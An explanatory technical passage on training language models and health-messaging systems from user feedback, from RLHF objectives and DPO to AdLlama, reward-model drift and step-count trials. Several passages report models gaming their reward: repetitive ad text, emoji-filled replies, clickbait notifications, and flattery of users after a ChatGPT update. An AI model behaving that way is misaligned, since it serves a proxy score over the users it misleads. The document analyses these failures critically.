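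Salemi and Zamani trained VAC on about 24,300 questions. Its answers averaged 0.469 on the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier. The same model reached 0.442 when it learned from numerical scores alone, and the best competing method, which plans each answer before writing it, reached 0.453. Human judges preferred VAC to the planning method in 44% of comparisons, preferred the planning method in 23% and called a tie in 33%. Both other methods scored higher than VAC on art and entertainment. Overall, VAC's gains levelled off by the third round of training.

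The critic, not a user, wrote all the criticism, working from a full description of what the asker wanted. Few people would type such a description into a walking app. The experiment therefore supports using written criticism for training, but it does not show how much a system could learn from a remark like "too long".

### Reinforcement learning and its brake

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring texts more likely. The model can discover wordings that no one has sent before. This is risky because the reward model has learned only from texts that people have seen, and its scores become less reliable as new texts differ more from those.

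The usual objective therefore includes a brake:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the starting model

Let π0(y) be the probability that the starting model writes text y, and π(y) the probability after training. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y) / π0(y)) over the texts that the trained model writes. It is zero if training has changed nothing. The larger β is, the closer the trained model stays to the starting model and the less it can change to increase reward.

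This objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't help, so r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π0(y)) must be the same for every text, where r(y) is the reward. Rearranging gives:

π(y) is proportional to π0(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

*EXACT* (2026) gives the full proof. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

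The starting model uses the teasing questions in 10% of messages, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than all other messages. At β = 0.5, training multiplies their weight by exp(0.5 / 0.5) = 2.72, so their share rises to 0.1 × 2.72 / (0.1 × 2.72 + 0.9), or about 23%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5) = 148, and the share rises to about 94%. In the table, all other messages have a reward of zero, and the calculations show why each β leads to a different result.

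| Share of teasing questions | Average reward | Distance | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (starting model) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 23% | 0.12 | 0.07 | **0.08** | 0.11 |
| 94% | 0.47 | 1.96 | −0.51 | **0.28** |
| 100% | 0.50 | 2.30 | −0.65 | 0.27 |

The same half-point advantage can therefore make a style modestly more common or put it in nearly every message, depending on β. If the advantage comes from a quirk of the reward model and not from something people like, a low β still spreads that style to nearly every message. Because the formula multiplies the starting probabilities, a style that the starting model never uses stays at zero, however high its reward.

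Direct preference optimisation uses the formula in reverse. Any trained model implies a set of rewards, so a team can put those rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Meta's character team uses this method for small, urgent fixes to style and safety. Salemi and Zamani tried it on pairs of original and revised answers, but training the model to imitate the revised answer generally worked as well or better. They suspect that the two answers became too similar to treat one as better than the other.

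### AdLlama, trained on past clicks

Jiang and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text on Facebook. For years, some advertisers had run several texts with the same picture and audience, so Meta could attribute differences in clicks to the wording. The 7 million pairs came from these ads. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a fairly small language model, against the resulting reward model and called the trained model AdLlama.

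During training, the model tended to write longer and longer ads, so the team subtracted a penalty for length from the reward score. After a certain number of steps, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose a version from before that point, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human judgements.

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate well-written ads. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate, the share of ad views that led to a click, was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1%.

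The size of the effect is uncertain. The published standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, and simply dividing all clicks by all views gives rates of 3.44% and 3.04%. Part of the gain may also have come from advertisers with AdLlama creating 18.5% more variations, which gave Facebook's delivery software more texts to choose from. Because both groups had an AI tool, the test didn't measure how either model compares with advertisers working alone.

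### What a gain in clicks says about readers

At those rates, AdLlama brought about two extra clicks per thousand views. Jiang and colleagues describe clicks as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on. Even purchases would mainly measure the advertiser's gain. The test counted every click as a success, whether the reader found a product they wanted or followed a tempting line to a page that disappointed them.

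Kuaishou's experience suggests that the second kind of click is a real concern. Its users were much more likely to click on notifications that named a pop idol or gave a specific number. Bie and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could amplify these shortcuts until the text no longer matched the video, and they decided to stay with fine-tuning and selection for now. Their filter on viewing time partly checks whether a click benefited the user, since a person who feels misled will probably close the video quickly.

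A walking app could apply the same idea by training only on messages that people opened and then followed with a walk. People who were about to walk anyway would still distort the data.

### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model is trained on reactions from a particular period, so its accuracy can fall as the messages and users change. Meta's character team could measure how quickly this happened because it released a series of new models. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with human annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from the September batch but only 57.2% from the October batch. Adding the October data raised agreement on the October batch to 72.1% and left agreement on the September batch almost unchanged. Recent data also improved the chat model. In a live test, active users engaged 10.6% more with a model trained on recent conversations than with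 one trained on older ones.

Optimising hard against a reward model can also make its scores unreliable. For version 12 of Meta's model, a reward model trained on user traffic scored the new replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on internal testers' chats, scored the new replies higher in only 43.7% of comparisons. Consistent with the second model's scores, engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test, and the replies had become full of emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat any rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

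They also chose not to use predicted thumbs-up reactions as a reward for reinforcement learning. Users rarely press the button after a clarifying question, so the reward would favour long answers over asking what the person meant. It could also teach the model to flatter users, as happened with a well-known ChatGPT update.

Nextdoor ran an automated daily check that compared its reward model's predictions with fresh clicks from two groups of users. One group received only subject lines taken from the posts' first words, and the other received only subject lines written by ChatGPT. A fall in accuracy of more than 10% triggered retraining. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason for this, which is that users' tastes change after the model is trained. The drawback of the check is that the ChatGPT group keeps getting subject lines that do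 worse on average.

### Forgetting

Training a model on one kind of message can damage abilities that those messages don't require. By its seventh version, Meta's character model scored lower on several standard tests than the Llama model it started from.

| Test | Starting model | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 68.0% | 50.5% |
| Short programming tasks (MBPP) | 86.0% | 66.6% |
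| School-level arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95.1% | 92.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 83.6% | 79.5% |

These losses came despite the common precaution of mixing some of the original training data into each round. A chat character probably doesn't need difficult mathematics, but a health app may have problems if a model trained to write cheerful reminders becomes worse at adding up a week's steps or copying a dose correctly. Engagement figures wouldn't show this, so the team needs to test the model on a fixed set of such tasks before each release.

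### Updates that fit the average user

When all users share one model, reinforcement learning can turn a small majority preference into nearly uniform output. Suppose 60% of an app's users prefer short messages and 40% prefer long ones. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their preferences together gives short messages an advantage of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often, training at β = 0.1 makes 98% of messages short. The share is 69% at β = 0.5 and 60% at β = 1, where it matches the proportion of users who prefer short messages. In all three cases, users who prefer long messages get them less often than before training, even though they told the app what they like.

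Giving the reward model information about the reader avoids this, but it takes more computing because the system has to choose a message for each person. Nextdoor sent each post to about 600 people on average and saved most of its computing by picking one subject line for all of them.

The average also leans towards whoever reacts most. OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, met this problem with an assistant that suggests things to ask when a person opens it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, trained its language model on whether people clicked any of the suggestions, using a method that learns from yes-or-no outcomes without pairs. To stop heavy users from dominating, they grouped people by activity and gave each record a weight based on the group's click rate:

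weight = 0.5 + 1 / (1 + e^−(average click rate − group's click rate))

The rates are in percentage points. With an average of 1%, a record from a group that clicks 3% of the time gets a weight of 0.62, and one from a group that clicks 0.5% of the time gets 1.12. A second weight reflects how highly OPPO's ranking software scored the suggestions, and the system drops records that are too old. In a live test against a standard version of the same training method, the click rate rose from 0.95% to 1.61%. The test covered all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the activity weights contributed or whether the less active users were the ones who benefited.

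## How to test whether learning helped, with evidence from health messages

In a trial of an adaptive messaging system, people often start getting messages at the same time as an algorithm starts learning which ones to send. If the participants then walk more, the messages alone may be the reason. The walking app might have done just as well by sending Ines a randomly chosen reminder every afternoon.

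### What each comparison can show

Comparing people with their own past is the least reliable test. *Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week trial of coaching by a language model. The share of participants who got the recommended 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% in the coached group, but it also rose from 41% to 71% in the control group, so the first increase alone doesn't show that coaching helped. Daily steps rose in both groups, and by 692 more in the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. People often join such trials when they already feel ready to exercise, so they tend to improve whatever the app does.

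A control group without messages removes this problem, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of messaging and learning. To isolate learning, a trial needs a group that gets messages from the same bank, equally often, chosen by a policy that does not learn. The trial can then test whether learning beats having no information about what works, if that policy picks at random, or whether it beats the designers' judgement, if the policy follows a fixed rule. The fixed-rule comparison is closer to the choice a team faces when deciding whether to build a bandit.

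### PEARL, a trial with all four groups

PEARL, the large Fitbit trial mentioned earlier, included all of these comparisons. According to *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Google and elsewhere randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups for 60 days. One group got no nudges beyond Fitbit's standard notifications. The other three groups got one nudge a day, in the morning or the afternoon, from a shared bank of about 155 texts on six themes, such as planning and social opportunity.

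The random group got nudges with a random theme at a random time. In the fixed group, each person's nudges were weighted towards the barriers to exercise they had reported in an initial survey. In the learning group, a contextual bandit chose among the 12 combinations of theme and time, and the team retrained it every week on the pooled data. Its reward was the change from a person's usual step count in the 24 hours after a nudge. All three messaging groups got one nudge a day, so the number of messages cannot explain a difference between them.

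The table gives the differences in daily steps, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | What it measures | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nudges against none | Messaging | 78 (−79 to 234) | 63 (−102 to 228) |
| Learning against none | Messaging and learning | 296 (140 to 452) | 210 (46 to 374) |
| Learning against random | Learning | 218 (64 to 372) | 147 (−15 to 309) |
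| Fixed rule against random | The survey's value | −20 (−172 to 132) | 12 (−148 to 172) |

In the second month, the learning group walked 210 more steps a day than the group without nudges, after allowing for where each group started. Random nudges account for 63 of those steps and learning for the other 147. A trial with only a learning group and a control group would have shown the 210-step difference, but not how much of it came from learning.

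The 147-step result is not firmly established. The team named four comparisons as its main tests, all for the second month, and none was statistically significant. The comparison between learning and no nudges did reach significance, but it was not one of the four. The clearer results from the first month were secondary, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons. It also registered the trial retrospectively, which makes it harder for outsiders to confirm what it planned in advance.

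The analysis covers 7,711 people, or 57% of those enrolled, because the rest withdrew, had too little step data or turned out not to meet the entry criteria. The share analysed ranged from 55% in the group without nudges to 59% in the learning group. If people who stop wearing a tracker have also stopped walking, these uneven losses could bias the comparison slightly.

The trial may also have underestimated the effect of learning. The published description is inconsistent about how many of the learning group's nudges were chosen at random for exploration. The formula gives 70% to 80%, but a remark just after it implies 20% to 30%. If the higher figures are right, PEARL compared a mostly random policy with a completely random one.

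The fixed rule's failure suggests that asking people about their barriers is a poor substitute for watching how they respond. The rule often sent nudges about physical opportunities to exercise, the theme that people rated worst. Their comments suggest that some of them didn't have the pavements or stairs they needed to follow the texts' advice.

### DIAMANTE and the number of messages

Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, report a larger gain from a much smaller trial. The trial, DIAMANTE, followed people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. All three groups answered a weekly question about their mood. Two also got up to two texts a day, one giving feedback on their steps and one offering motivation. The random group got randomly chosen texts, while Thompson sampling chose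 the categories and timing of the learning group's texts.

| Group | Modelled daily steps at the start | Rise over 24 weeks | Modelled daily steps at the end | Raw average on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 3,197 | 606 (19%) | 3,803 | 2,277 |
| Random | 3,698 | 59 (1.6%) | 3,757 | 3,471 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 (3.9%) | 3,616 | 3,701 |

The learning group improved far more than the others, but it also started lowest, and by the end its modelled average was only 46 steps above the random group's. The modelled differences at the start were small enough to be chance. Even so, a group that starts during an unusually low period tends to return towards its usual level without help, and that rise will look like a benefit of learning.

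The learning group also got more texts, because both policies could send nothing and the bandit did so less often. The bandit sent no feedback text 6.0% of the time and no motivational text 9.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% and 24.3% for the random policy. As a result, the learning group got about 1.85 texts a day and the random group about 1.56, a difference of about 48 texts over the trial.

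The bandit may have learned that sending a text works better than sending none, which would make the extra texts part of the benefit of learning. But a team could get that benefit from a rule that always sends both texts. The 48 extra texts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because the random group's 260 or so texts gave it no detectable advantage over a weekly mood question. A random group sent as many texts as the learning group would have shown how much of the gap came from the extra texts.

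The researchers planned for 276 participants but recruited 195, partly because of the pandemic, and analysed 168. They left out people who never installed the app or deleted it at once, people with fewer than 28 days of step data, and five people with implausibly high counts. The remaining participants also had gaps in their step data, averaging 14 days in the learning group, 20 in the random group and 26 in the control group. Phones counted the steps, so a text about yesterday's total might have led some people to carry their phones more without walking any further.

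Daily steps rose by an estimated 3.6 each day in the learning group, 3.3 more than in the random group, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.9 for the difference. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the statistical model included a separate average number of steps for each person but not a separate trend. Each day in a long series from one person was therefore counted almost as new evidence about the whole group's trend.

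People's own trends surely vary, because some people recover from an injury and others lose interest. If those trends varied with a standard deviation of 10 steps per day, for example, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 7.0 and would no longer exclude zero.

The result also depended on where participants were recruited. Among the 63 patients recruited through public clinics in San Francisco, the learning group's steps rose by 31%, and its trend differed significantly from those of the other groups. Among the 105 people recruited online, the learning group's steps rose by 12%, and the three groups' trends did not differ significantly. *The Impact of an Adaptive mHealth Intervention* (Leng, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2025) examined another outcome, patients' ratings of communication with their healthcare providers, and found no significant differences between the groups.

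### REINFORCE, a trial without generic messages

The REINFORCE trial tested whether a bandit could help people take their diabetes pills. In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 patients to receive or not receive daily texts for six months. The bandit chose which of five features to include in each text, such as positive or negative framing, a mention of loved ones, or the number of days the patient had taken their pills in the past week. Patients in both groups kept their pills in bottles that recorded each opening.

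Patients who got the texts took 74.3% of their doses on average, compared with 67.7% for the others. After adjustment for differences between the groups at the start, the gap grew from 6.6 to 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The result depends heavily on this adjustment, because the published spread of the data implies an interval for the unadjusted gap of about −9 to 22 points, which includes zero. The team had expected adherence to vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12.5 points, but it was around 30, so the estimate from 60 patients was much less precise than planned.

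Even if the texts raised adherence by the full 13.6 points, the trial can't show that learning contributed, because it had no group that received generic texts. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this. They left out such a group partly to test the highest effect the programme could have.

They do point to two signs that the bandit learned. It moved from negative towards positive framing over the months, though a policy can change its choices because of a few lucky results. By the end, the five features also explained more than 40% of the daily variation in adherence, but a model can get better at predicting who will take their pills without getting more people to take them.

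Comparing the results of different texts doesn't help much either. Patients took 90.7% of their doses on days when the text reported their past week, and 76% to 81% on days when it used the other features. The report may have encouraged them. It may also have gone more often to patients who were already doing well, since the bandit's inputs included each patient's characteristics and whether they had already taken that day's medicine.

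### Micro-randomised trials

A micro-randomised trial deals with this problem by randomising the same person repeatedly, with a known probability each time. HeartSteps, an app that suggests short bouts of activity, is the standard example. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) describes its first trial, in which 37 sedentary adults used the app for 42 days. Each person had five decision points a day, making 7,770 in all, and at each one the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) breaks this down into a 30% chance of a suggestion to walk and a 30% chance of one to interrupt sitting.

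The researchers compared steps in the 30 minutes after each decision point. They chose a short window because some suggestions asked only for a brief break from sitting, and a full hour of ordinary movement could have hidden their effect.

A micro-randomised trial compares each person with themselves, so researchers can learn a lot from few people. Average daily steps among DIAMANTE's participants had a standard deviation of roughly 2,300. If an ordinary trial split 37 such people into two groups, chance alone would typically make the groups differ by more than 700 steps a day. In a micro-randomised trial, a person who always walks a lot does so after both kinds of decision, so these differences between people mostly cancel out.

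Researchers can also use the method to see when a message stops working, by comparing suggestions with no message in the first week and again in the sixth. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions: Data Analysis Methods* (2020) lists habituation and the burden of repeated messages as important questions for HeartSteps. In their review of earlier work, Song and colleagues report that HeartSteps prompts raised step counts immediately but that the gains shrank over time.

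A rise in activity in the half hour after a message doesn't prove that people became more active overall, because someone who walks at three o'clock may skip the walk they would have taken at five. The first HeartSteps trial also didn't test learning, because the probabilities of sending a message stayed the same throughout.

Later versions of HeartSteps did learn, which makes them harder to analyse. Suppose an algorithm sends a suggestion with probability 0.8 at lunchtime and 0.2 in the evening, and the suggestions have no effect.

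| Time | Steps in the next half hour | Suggestion sent | Nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunchtime | 400 | 80 times | 20 times |
| Evening | 100 | 20 times | 80 times |

The average is 340 steps after a suggestion and 160 without one, so the useless suggestions appear to add 180 steps. Dividing each result by the probability of the action the app took corrects this. A result after a lunchtime suggestion then counts 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times, and one after an evening suggestion counts 1 / 0.2 = 5 times. Both averages become 250, so the estimated effect is zero.

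Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, also randomised every decision while it learned. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) describes a trial in which everyone got the learning version. Such a trial can estimate whether a prompt improved the next brushing, but without a second group that got prompts at random, it can't show whether learning helped participants brush better.

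Data from an earlier study are a weak substitute for that second group. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the designers had records of 32 people who brushed for 28 days without messages. But those were different people, using earlier versions of the toothbrush and app.

Poorly timed prompts could also weaken the measured effect. Oralytics scheduled its decisions around the brushing times that participants gave before the trial, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that such times can drift from people's real habits. A prompt that arrives after someone has brushed can't improve that brushing. The trial would measure the effect of prompts as the app sent them, but not what better-timed prompts could achieve. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) uses data from 68 of the participants to test a method for scheduling decisions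 ahead of brushing when brushing times are uncertain.

### Learning or luck in HeartSteps

A trial in which everyone gets the learning version can still help answer the narrower question of whether the algorithm found real patterns or followed random ones. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, examined this in a later HeartSteps trial with 91 people who had stage 1 hypertension. Each person had a separate Thompson-sampling algorithm, which updated every night and kept the probability of a suggestion between 0.2 and 0.8.

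For some people, the algorithm predicted a benefit from suggestions on nearly every day of the 90-day period. It is tempting to conclude that it had learned something about them. But an algorithm that acts on its own estimates can produce steady trends from noise, so the researchers checked how often this would happen by chance:

1. They counted the people for whom the predicted benefit was almost always positive or almost always negative. There were 18 among the 63 people with enough data.
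2. They built a simulated version of each person for whom suggestions had no effect, while keeping the rest of the data as close to the original as possible.
3. They ran the algorithm on these simulated people 500 times.
4. They compared the simulated results with the real ones.

About 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count than 18, so luck could explain the total. The direction of the predictions was more informative, because they were positive for 17 of the 18 people, more than in any simulated trial. The individual pattern rarely appeared by chance for 13 of the 18, but it could easily have been luck for the other five.

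This is reasonable evidence that the algorithm detected a benefit for many users, but weaker evidence that different people needed different treatment, because the algorithm nearly always learned that suggestions helped the person. A rule that sent everybody more suggestions might have captured much of the benefit. The simulations also relied on a simple linear model of how people respond, and they can't show how many steps the learning added.

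### Testing a new policy on old data

As explained earlier, a team can reweight a log of random choices to estimate how always sending one message would have worked. The method, called inverse propensity weighting or importance sampling, also covers new policies that mix several messages. Each logged result gets a weight:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability in the log

If the app sent a message with probability 0.25 and the new policy would send it with probability 0.75, the result counts three times. In the following example, the app recorded whether people went for a walk on each of 1,000 evenings.

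| Message | Evenings | Walks | Logged probability | New probability | Weight | Weighted walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress feedback | 250 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 300 |
| Any other | 750 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/3 | 50 |

People walked on 250 of the 1,000 evenings, or 25%. The weighted total is 350, so the estimate for the new policy is 35%.

This estimate is less precise than 1,000 evenings would suggest, because it depends mostly on the 250 evenings with progress feedback. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

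effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,333, so the log gives about as much precision as 430 evenings under the new policy. More precision is lost when the new policy often sends messages that the old one rarely sent. Suppose the new policy always sends a message that the old one sent with probability 0.05. Only about 50 of the 1,000 evenings are then useful, each with a weight of 20. At a walking rate of 40%, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points if the message had been sent on all 1,000 evenings.

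Setting a minimum probability for each option limits this problem. In HeartSteps, no choice had a probability below 20%, so no weight can exceed 5. PEARL's bandit had 12 options. If it explored 20% of the time, an option it didn't favour had a probability of only 1.7% and could have a weight of 60. A team can also cap large weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased.

PEARL used importance sampling to train its policy as well. Without the importance weights, training would have favoured nudges the system had already sent often.

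The method works well for single decisions but badly for long sequences. To estimate the effect of ten evenings under a new policy, the team must multiply the ten weights, because each message may change how the person reacts to the next one. If every weight is 3, the product is 59,049, and a few people will dominate the result. Logs are therefore good for ruling out poor policies without a new trial, but to find out whether Ines will still use the app in six months, the team has to give different groups different policies for six months.

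### Five message designs and the limits of ratings

The walking study by Hofer and colleagues was also micro-randomised, since the app re-randomised each person to one of the five message designs every day. Participants found texts by a language model more helpful than templates, but letting a bandit pick the kind of message added no detectable benefit. After adjustment for the participant, the kind of message and other factors, templates chosen by the bandit scored 0.1 points lower than those chosen at random, well within the margin of error.

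The study had little chance of showing that the bandit helped. In the adjusted results, messages about the benefits of exercise scored 0.23 points higher than self-monitoring messages, while messages about the downsides of inactivity scored 0.30 lower and comparisons with others 0.22 lower. A policy that always sent the best kind from the first day would therefore beat random choice by only about 0.3 points. The bandit had to learn which kind was best, and its template messages received fewer than 200 ratings over the four weeks. With samples of that size, the study could barely have detected even the full 0.3-point difference.

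The language model's tendency to pick messages about the benefits of exercise happened to suit these participants, so the model selected messages well without any feedback. It might do worse with a group that preferred another kind of message.

Attrition was high. Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 completed at least one daily survey and 28 completed the final one. Active participants each gave about 17 of a possible 28 ratings. People who disliked the messages may have stopped answering, although Hofer and colleagues note that those who stayed gave plenty of low ratings. Song and colleagues analysed the same ratings, so their paper is not independent evidence.

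Ratings are also a doubtful measure of how well messages work. Song and colleagues found that people gave slightly higher ratings when they were in a better mood. In the interviews, nine participants ranked ten messages, learned how the app had produced each one, and then ranked the same messages again. The average rank of messages from the language model without history worsened from 3.5 to 4.1, while that of the bandit's templates improved from 7.2 to 6.6.

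PEARL's exit survey shows why approval ratings need a comparison group. Among respondents in the group that got no nudges, 49% said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, and 11% gave a favourable rating for how well the nudges suited them. The figures were 78% and 37% in the learning group, and 74% and 27% in the random group. Some of this approval presumably reflects goodwill towards Fitbit or the study, so the learning group's figures mean little without the random group's for comparison.

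*Bloom* shows that attitudes can improve without a matching change in behaviour. The coached group gained more than the control group on several survey measures of mindset, but not in step count.

### What the health trials suggest together

Of these trials, only PEARL and DIAMANTE compared learning with random messages on a measure of behaviour. Learning did better in both, by 147 steps a day in PEARL's second month and by 547 in DIAMANTE's modelled gains over 24 weeks. DIAMANTE's difference may be larger because its bandit had longer to learn, or because its patients had more to gain. But DIAMANTE had only about 55 people in each group, and trials that small can usually detect only large effects, so their significant results are often overestimates. PEARL's smaller figure deserves more weight because PEARL analysed about 35 times as many people per group and kept the number of messages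 equal.

An extra 147 steps is about a minute and a half of walking, or 2.6% of what PEARL's learning group walked before the trial. That could matter across millions of users if it lasted, but PEARL's data are also compatible with no benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of this size, a trial would need to analyse about 4,900 people in each group, two and a half times as many as PEARL did. A health app with a few hundred users can't run such a trial, but it could use micro-randomisation to test whether its messages have a short-term effect and drop the ones that don't.

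The algorithms often learned simple things. DIAMANTE's bandit seldom chose to send no message, and HeartSteps' algorithm learned that suggestions helped many of its users. PEARL's learning group got about 10% more nudges about people's ability to exercise than the random group did, and 7% more nudges in the later time slot. People's earlier step patterns, weight and age influenced PEARL's bandit most, and none of these changes from day to day.

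A further group could show how much of the benefit depends on matching messages to individuals. This group would get the same overall mix of messages as the learning group, but who got which message, and when, would be random. If it did as well as the learning group, the team could replace the bandit with a fixed rule that sends the same mix. None of these trials included such a group.

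## How a system's past choices distort its later data

A trial shows how a learning system performs over a few weeks or months. A system that stays in use after the trial keeps retraining on data that its own choices have shaped. It collects responses only to the messages it sent, so its estimates for other messages can stay wrong. Its messages can also change what people like, what they do and whether they keep using the app.

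### How a better message gets locked out

Suppose an app has two new messages, A and B. People open A 12% of the time and B 10% of the time, but the app starts with no data on either. It sends each message 20 times, and from then on it always sends the one with the higher open rate so far.

With a true open rate of 12%, A has a 0.88^20 = 7.8% chance of getting no opens in 20 sends. With a true open rate of 10%, B has a 1 − 0.9^20 = 87.8% chance of getting at least one. Both happen in 0.078 × 0.878 = 6.8% of runs. In those runs, the app never sends A again, because A's recorded open rate stays at zero and B's can never fall that low.

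The system often settles on B even when A gets one open, which gives A a rate of 5%. In about 12% of runs, A gets exactly one open while B's rate starts above 5% and never drops to that level. At least 18% of runs therefore settle on the worse message.

Now suppose that 5% of the time, the app sends the message that looks worse. If A started with 0 opens out of 20, another 500 sends would add about 60 opens and raise its open rate to 11.5%. A's observed rate would then have roughly an 86% chance of being above B's. If it isn't, the app still sends A some of the time, until it corrects the mistake.

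This exploration causes a small, permanent loss of opens. Once A leads, the app still sends B 5% of the time, which loses 0.1 opens per 100 sends. Without exploration, the app gets stuck on B in at least 18% of runs, and those runs lose 2 opens per 100 sends. That averages about 0.37 per 100 across all runs, more than three times the loss from exploring.

### Recommenders trained on their own output

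*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) reports a larger simulation of this problem. The 100 simulated users had fixed preferences, so any change in behaviour had to come from the recommendations. In each round, ten new items appeared and every user picked one item they hadn't had before. Users could judge nearly all of an item's value to them in advance, but they favoured items near the top of the list. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

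Four of the recommenders learned from behaviour, ranking items by overall popularity, the user's own past choices, the choices of the user's friends, or patterns across all users (matrix factorisation). For comparison, one recommender ranked items at random and another used people's true preferences.

The researchers measured the overlap between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number at least one had picked. If two people each pick 10 items and 4 are the same, the overlap is 4 / 16 = 0.25. The researchers paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then subtracted the overlap the same pair had under ideal recommendations. A positive difference meant that the users' choices were more alike than their tastes justified.

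A little excess overlap appeared and then faded when the recommenders trained only once, but it kept growing when they retrained every round, with no matching gain in how much users valued their items. Users who got less value generally had more excess overlap, so the average didn't show a loss for people with unusual tastes. Popularity ranking increased the similarity between randomly paired users the most, and ranking by a user's own past choices increased it the least.

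Chaney and colleagues also point out that a test on logged behaviour favours recommenders similar to the one that was running when the data was collected. In a preliminary test, weighting the data to correct for past recommendations increased the value users got and reduced the excess overlap. A messaging app that sends one message at a time gives people even less chance to show what else they would have liked, so it needs such weights at least as much.

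### When exposure changes interest

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption that preferences are fixed. They simulated a system that showed one user five of 100 items at a time. For a typical favoured item, each click raised the user's interest slightly and each showing without a click lowered it. At the fastest rate of change they simulated, 100 more clicks than non-clicks would raise the chance of a click from 50% to 73%.

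The researchers measured how far the user's interests had moved from where they started. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster drift than Thompson sampling, which caused faster drift than an upper-confidence-bound rule. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift. Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both its choices and the user's top interests to about five items.

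Better prediction made the narrowing worse, because an accurate system keeps showing the items whose appeal is already growing. Exploration slowed the drift but did not stop it while the set of items stayed the same. Steadily adding new items stopped the drift for Thompson sampling, but not for the recommender with exact knowledge.

These results assume that exposure reinforces interest without limit. Jiang and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, interest in an item eventually becomes extreme if the system keeps showing it. The simulation can therefore compare how fast interests drift, but it can't show whether real people's interests drift at all. Duolingo's reminders had the opposite problem, since people responded less to templates they had seen recently. A language model could keep supplying new texts, but this might not help if people tire of a theme and every text repeats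 it, such as competing with others.

### Retraining that settles

When behaviour changes, the usual response is to retrain the model on recent data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of retraining when the model itself causes the change. They call a prediction performative if acting on it alters the outcome it predicts. The following example adapts theirs to messages.

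In a hypothetical app, half of the users have been active today. If predictions had no effect, 60% of these active users and 40% of the others would open a message. But the app gives more prominent notifications to users with higher predicted open rates. Each percentage point that a prediction is above 50% raises the true open rate by 0.3 points, and each point below lowers it by the same amount. The app starts by predicting 50% for everyone, then repeatedly retrains on the latest results.

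| Retraining | Prediction for active users | Open rate with that prediction in use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| First | 60% | 63% |
| Second | 63% | 63.9% |
| Third | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% |

The final model is performatively stable, which means that no other model would fit the data it produces any better. Retraining it changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always reaches such a point if the loss is smooth and curved enough, and if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model:

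ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly a change in the data affects training, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

If people respond too strongly to the system's choices, retraining may never settle. Suppose the app sends Ines a reminder only when it predicts that she won't walk, and she walks only when reminded. It predicts no walk, reminds her, and she walks. After retraining, it predicts a walk, so it sends nothing and she stays at home, and the prediction is wrong again, as it will be after every retraining.

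### Settling in the wrong place

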